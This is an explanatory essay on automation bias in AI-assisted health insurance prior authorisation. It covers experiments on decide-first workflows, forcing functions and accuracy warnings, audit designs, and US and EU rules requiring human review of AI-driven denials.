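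These checks work only if the system stores every score, what appeared on the reviewer's screen, which documents the reviewer opened and what they decided. The insurer should also decide in advance which results would lead it to change the process. The most important result is how much more often reviewers wrongly deny the test cases when they see a wrong label than when they see none.

A regulator could do a smaller version by requiring insurers to keep those records, comparing requests near the cut-offs, and paying its own physicians to review a few hundred files blind. It could also send invented requests through cooperating doctors' offices, much as airports send people with hidden weapons through security. This would test the software, the summary and the reviewer together, although the regulator couldn't choose which requests the software labelled wrongly.

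A checklist would cost even less. One item, suggested by Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, is checking that staff know they tend to trust AI too much. They warn that relying on a checklist can mean assuming oversight works without ensuring that it does. An insurer could pass a checklist like this while its reviewers accepted 60% of labels unread. But they also warn that proper testing takes money and expertise that small firms may lack. One compromise they suggest is to start with a checklist and run tests where its results are unclear.

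It is not clear whether any insurer or regulator runs an audit of this kind. The decision-timing tools that one insurer described to the NAIC would be only a small part of one. Mello and colleagues report that many insurers don't even document how accurate their models are, and that the federal standards for AI in Medicare Advantage prior authorisation don't require plans to have a process for ensuring compliance. They urge insurers to monitor more than speed and denial rates, but they don't describe any insurer that tests whether reviewers defer. An insurer could be running such tests without publishing the results.

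## Workflow changes and legal rules meant to keep review independent

If an insurer's audit shows reviewers following wrong labels, the insurer could hide the labels, show them later, or make reviewers do more before accepting one. Researchers have tested several such changes. Some reduce the harm from wrong advice, but they tend to slow review or reduce the benefit of good advice.

### Deciding before seeing the score

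The most obvious change is to have reviewers record a decision before the software shows its own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's answers alongside each image. The other eight gave provisional answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

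The AI influenced radiologists less when they made their own decision before seeing its answers. The software flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so the researchers could compare findings on either side of that threshold. A flag raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by about 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's answers at once, and by 11 points among those who decided first. The order made a difference mostly for findings that weren't life-threatening, perhaps because radiologists looked carefully for the dangerous ones either way.

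But the radiologists who decided first hardly used the AI afterwards. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of the answers the AI disagreed with, even though the AI was more accurate (94% against their 90%). The table shows the results for findings on which experts usually agree.

| When radiologists saw the AI's answer | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
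|---|---|---|
| At once | 96% | 62% |
| After deciding | 94% | 66% |

These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first raises accuracy by four percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. In the invented insurance example, exactly a third of the 240 "likely not met" labels are wrong, so deciding first would prevent about three wrongful denials and cause about three wrongful approvals. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrongful denial is than a wrongful approval.

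A newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), found that people can make good use of a second opinion. Seventy American physicians worked through written cases with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Some saw the chatbot's analysis first, and others answered first. The chatbot then compared its analysis with the physician's, listed where they disagreed and commented on each diagnosis.

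Physicians scored 75% without the chatbot, 82% when it gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The difference between the two AI-assisted scores could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored clearly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about nine points, than those who saw it second. The AI alone scored 87%, so the trial mainly measured how much physicians gain from good advice and provides little evidence about how well either order protects them from bad advice.

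When the AI came second, physicians' scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The physicians were evidently more willing to change their minds than the veterinary radiologists, possibly because the chatbot explained each disagreement instead of just marking it.

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians could influence the AI. In a sample of cases where the physician went first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An insurer that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the software store its answer before the reviewer types anything, even if the reviewer sees that answer later.

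Deciding first added little time in either study. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. The physicians spent ten to eleven minutes per case and took about a minute longer when they decided first, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was a minute and a half once the researchers excluded people who hadn't followed the instructions.

The change could add much more work in insurance, where reviewers may currently rely on a label instead of reading the file. A reviewer who used to accept 60% of labels without opening the files would now have to open them. The change is meant to make reviewers do this, but if the insurer still expects 60 decisions a day, they may make hurried guesses instead of copying labels.

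### Making people stop and think

Deciding first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick judgement so that the person thinks more carefully. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion in an experiment with 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first.

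| Help from the AI | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation after a forcing step | 57% | 27% |

The forcing steps undid a little less than half of the damage from wrong suggestions. They didn't significantly change overall accuracy, so participants must have lost some of the benefit of correct suggestions. The averages imply that accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If the AI had been wrong on one meal in 20 instead of one in four, and people had responded the same way, the forcing steps would have reduced overall accuracy by about four points.

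Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, people tended to do worst on cases the AI got wrong when they trusted the system and liked using it. So an insurer that chose the screen design its reviewers said they preferred might choose the one that misled them most.

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps clearly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking find the best complete answer (the right ingredient and the best replacement). The improvement for everyone else was smaller and could have been due to chance.

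The participants were online workers choosing side dishes. A step that makes someone think for 15 minutes may also become a reflex after six months. A reviewer who sees the same "Are you sure?" box 60 times a day will soon stop reading it. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some research has found that forcing steps made automation bias worse, and it mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

An insurer could require the extra step only for denials, the more dangerous decision. Reviewers would have to cite the relevant page and criterion before denying a request but could approve it with one click. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, people accepted more figures, both correct and incorrect, when rejecting one took extra work. Reviewers would probably deny fewer requests for the same reason, and the insurer would then pay for more care that didn't meet its criteria.

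### Explanations, training and warnings

Reviewers may miss the software's mistakes even when they can see an explanation of its answer. In the meal experiment, people who saw an explanation straight away found the right ingredient in only 8% of the meals the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead treat its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

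Studies of clinicians also suggest that explanations are an unreliable safeguard against a model's errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, describes a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

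Explanations might work better in coverage review if the reviewer can check them quickly. A reviewer can verify "Criterion: six weeks of therapy. Found: four weeks, page 12" in a few seconds, but not a list of the factors behind a probability. However, confirming that page 12 says four weeks would still give the reviewer no reason to look for evidence elsewhere in the record, such as on page 31.

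Training is appealing because it is cheap and doesn't change the workflow. Mello and colleagues recommend it, noting that some of the administrative staff they observed at Stanford who prepare coverage requests understood very little about how generative AI works. Training alone is unlikely to be enough. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial had already taken a course on AI, but planted errors still cut the share of cases in which their top diagnosis was correct from 91% to 76%.

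Warnings about accuracy have some newer support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists helping users form accurate expectations of a system as a possible remedy for automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 72 AI-trained physicians, who diagnosed six written cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage and a red, amber or green light for the likely accuracy of each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

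If the whole improvement came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on those cases, a large effect for a small addition to the screen. But the trial tested the general warning to be careful together with the case-by-case light, which shows physicians which cases need that care.

The light is another sorting label. Three other AI models produced the ratings behind it, so physicians may have become more accurate by deferring to a better machine. This could work well as long as the checking models make different mistakes from the first one. Other models should be able to spot an error that a researcher planted in ChatGPT's answer fairly easily. But if page 31 never reached the insurer's system, every model would miss it and the light would be green.

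### Keeping AI summaries out of complex reviews

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, leaving medical professionals to assess complex ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommended denial. They accept that this requires thorough human review "even if less time is saved". They also want insurers to apply the most scrutiny to tools that could wrongly signal that a request can't be approved.

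The proposal fits the evidence well. Removing both the label and the summary prevents double counting and the errors of omission that an incomplete summary can cause, and insurers could still automate approvals.

Insurers and vendors reasonably reply that people miss things in long files too. A tool that finds the right page, like the one UnitedHealthcare tested, can help the patient as well as save time. Mello and colleagues agree that AI could reduce delays by approving clear requests and could help doctors submit complete ones. They also point out that many claim denials appear to be wrong, whether a person or older software made them. Federal rules now require faster prior authorisation decisions, which leaves reviewers less time to read each file.

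At eight minutes per file, the invented reviewer closes 60 requests a day. If reading a complex file properly takes 12 minutes, the same person closes 40, and the insurer needs 50% more reviewers for those requests. If it doesn't hire them, reviewers will have eight minutes for a 40-page file with nothing to guide them, and they might miss page 31 more often than they would with a mediocre summary.

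As a compromise, reviewers could decide first and use the software only when they intend to deny the request. The software would then search the file for evidence in the patient's favour that the reviewer might have missed. In the MRI example, it might find the note about the weak leg, and if it found nothing, the reviewer would have lost only a few seconds. This would keep much of the tool's value while preventing it from suggesting denials. Nobody appears to have tested this approach in coverage review, and reviewers might read less carefully if they expected the software to catch their mistakes.

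Even the full proposal doesn't change the queue. Reviewers still know that a complex request reached them because software didn't approve it. An attestation also doesn't show that reviewers judge the cases well, so their judgment would still need testing, for example with blind reviews and seeded cases.

### What laws require of the reviewer

American laws on AI and coverage mostly regulate who makes the denial. Some also say something about how that person should reach it.

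| Rules | Limit on software | Duty on the human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Can't replace the clinician who makes a denial | Must be a "clinical peer" |
| Iowa (House amendment) | Can do an initial review, but can't be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade | None stated in that provision |
| Arizona | None specific to software | Must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation |
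| California | Can't deny, delay or modify care on medical grounds | Must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Texas | Can't make a denial "wholly or partly" | None stated in that provision |
| Medicare Advantage | Can't decide medical necessity without considering individual circumstances | A health professional must review the denial |

Illinois has the simplest rule. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *215 ILCS 134/45*, an insurer may use an automated process, but only a clinical peer, roughly a clinician in a relevant field, can make an adverse determination on medical necessity. Several of the medical experiments found that expertise helps people resist bad advice, but a peer who saw "likely not met" at the top of the screen and agreed with it would still satisfy the rule.

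Iowa's governor signed a similar measure on 13 May 2026, according to Legilist's *HF 2635* (2026). The wording in the table comes from the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635 H-8080*, an amendment to the bill. "Sole basis" is a weak test for automation bias, because a reviewer who glances at the file and then follows the label has relied on something besides the software. (Legilist gives the law's effective date as 1 July 2026, while News From The States reports that it starts on 1 January.)

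Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) comes closest to requiring independence. Since the end of June 2026, an insurer's medical director has had to "exercise independent medical judgment" before the insurer denies a claim or prior authorisation on medical grounds. An earlier version would have banned the use of AI for such denials, but the final law doesn't mention AI. That makes it broader in one way, since it also stops the director from relying solely on a nurse's recommendation.

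The law has two weaknesses. The word "solely" again permits a great deal of deference. It also requires the director to "individually review the denial", which suggests that a person or system has already proposed one. A director who starts from a proposed denial is anchored to it before opening the file.

California's law is more specific about the evidence. *California SB 1120* (2024), as archived in AGORA, lists what the clinician must review and consider. It requires the written denial sent to the patient's doctor to name the responsible professional and give a direct phone number. A reviewer who may have to explain a decision to the patient's doctor has a reason to read the file. The law also requires insurers to review the tool's "performance, use, and outcomes" periodically. Regulators could read "use" and "outcomes" as covering how reviewers respond to the tool, though the stated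 aim of these reviews is to make the tool accurate and reliable.

The ban on software that delays care doesn't specify whether pended cases count as delays caused by the software. If an insurer raises its threshold for automatic approval, more patients wait for a human reviewer because of a score. An insurer would say that these requests are going through ordinary review.

The Texas Legislature considered a much stronger rule. The committee version of *Texas Senate Bill SB815* (2025) would have barred insurers from using software "in any way to suggest, recommend" or assist in a denial, which would have outlawed "likely not met" labels. It would also have required insurers to tell patients when they had used AI, and required a physician in the same or a similar specialty to make the denial. An amendment removed these provisions and left the ban on software that makes a denial "wholly or partly".

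Legislators deleted wording that would have made clear that a label partly makes the decision when a physician follows it, though someone could still argue that it does. The Texas Department of Insurance describes the law simply as prohibiting the use of AI to make an adverse determination. The more useful part of the final law may be the insurance commissioner's power to audit an insurer's use of these systems at any time, which could include asking for the scores, screens and decisions needed to audit reviewers.

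KFF reports that Medicare Advantage insurers can't base a decision about medical necessity on software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances, and that a health professional must review any medical necessity denial. An insurer therefore can't end a patient's nursing care only because similar patients usually leave on day 17, but that pattern could still influence a physician who also looks at the patient's records.

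None of the provisions in the table sets a minimum for how much of the file a reviewer must read, or requires an insurer to measure whether labels change decisions. They are better suited to preventing denials issued without anyone reading the file. KFF describes a case in which the Labor Department alleged that a large claims administrator had automatically denied claims in bulk without evaluating each one. The company settled by creating a fund to compensate patients. It would be far harder to prove that a physician opened the file but trusted the label too much.

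### Who the laws cover, and whether they will last

State laws do not cover many patients. Most workers with employer coverage are in plans where the employer pays medical costs itself, and a federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), generally exempts such employers from state insurance rules. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but KFF says no federal guidance yet explains what this means when an insurer uses AI.

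The federal government also wants to override many state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order then created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Trump administration has since published a framework asking Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with a national standard. When KFF reviewed the framework in May 2026, it was a set of recommendations, and it was unclear whether Congress would act on them.

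The framework would leave states free to enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. It is unclear whether rules on insurers' AI would count as general consumer protection or as AI regulation. Arizona's law might be safer than the others because it regulates how medical directors make decisions and does not mention AI.

### The European rule that names automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

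Awareness is a modest goal that an organisation could meet with a slide in a training course. Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. They check each other's work, but they aren't independent of the machine because both know it has proposed the match.

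The article was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include public authorities' decisions about benefits and healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. A private insurer's decision about whether to cover a particular scan doesn't clearly fall under either.

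### Whether requiring a human reviewer can backfire

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most depend on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people can't reliably do. The policies still make the algorithm seem safe. An agency can justify adopting a flawed tool by pointing to the person who makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

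Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to provide experimental evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Green wrote about governments, but insurers defend their software in a similar way, by saying that a clinician makes every denial. The batch denials that ProPublica reported at Cigna show how little review that can involve. A law that required only a physician's signature would have made those denials look better without making them more careful.

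But human oversight sometimes works. Call workers in Allegheny County noticed many of the wrong scores that a software fault produced, because they had heard the call and could check the family's records. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee these systems, but it supports Green's demand for evidence, since many insurance reviewers may not work under the same conditions.

Dropping the requirement could also make matters worse. Software can refuse 300,000 requests almost for free, whereas physicians who spend 12 minutes reading each file would need 60,000 hours. That expense discourages an insurer from questioning requests it would probably approve anyway. A named physician can also answer a doctor's phone call or a lawyer's questions. Both benefits depend on the physician reading the file, and naming a physician carries the risk Green describes, that an overworked reviewer takes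 the blame for a system someone else designed.

A regulator could keep the requirement for human review and apply Green's test to the "likely not met" label. Any insurer could have clinicians review requests without a pre-score. Before showing them the label, an insurer would have to demonstrate, on cases with known answers, that its reviewers wrongly deny no more patients with the label than without it.
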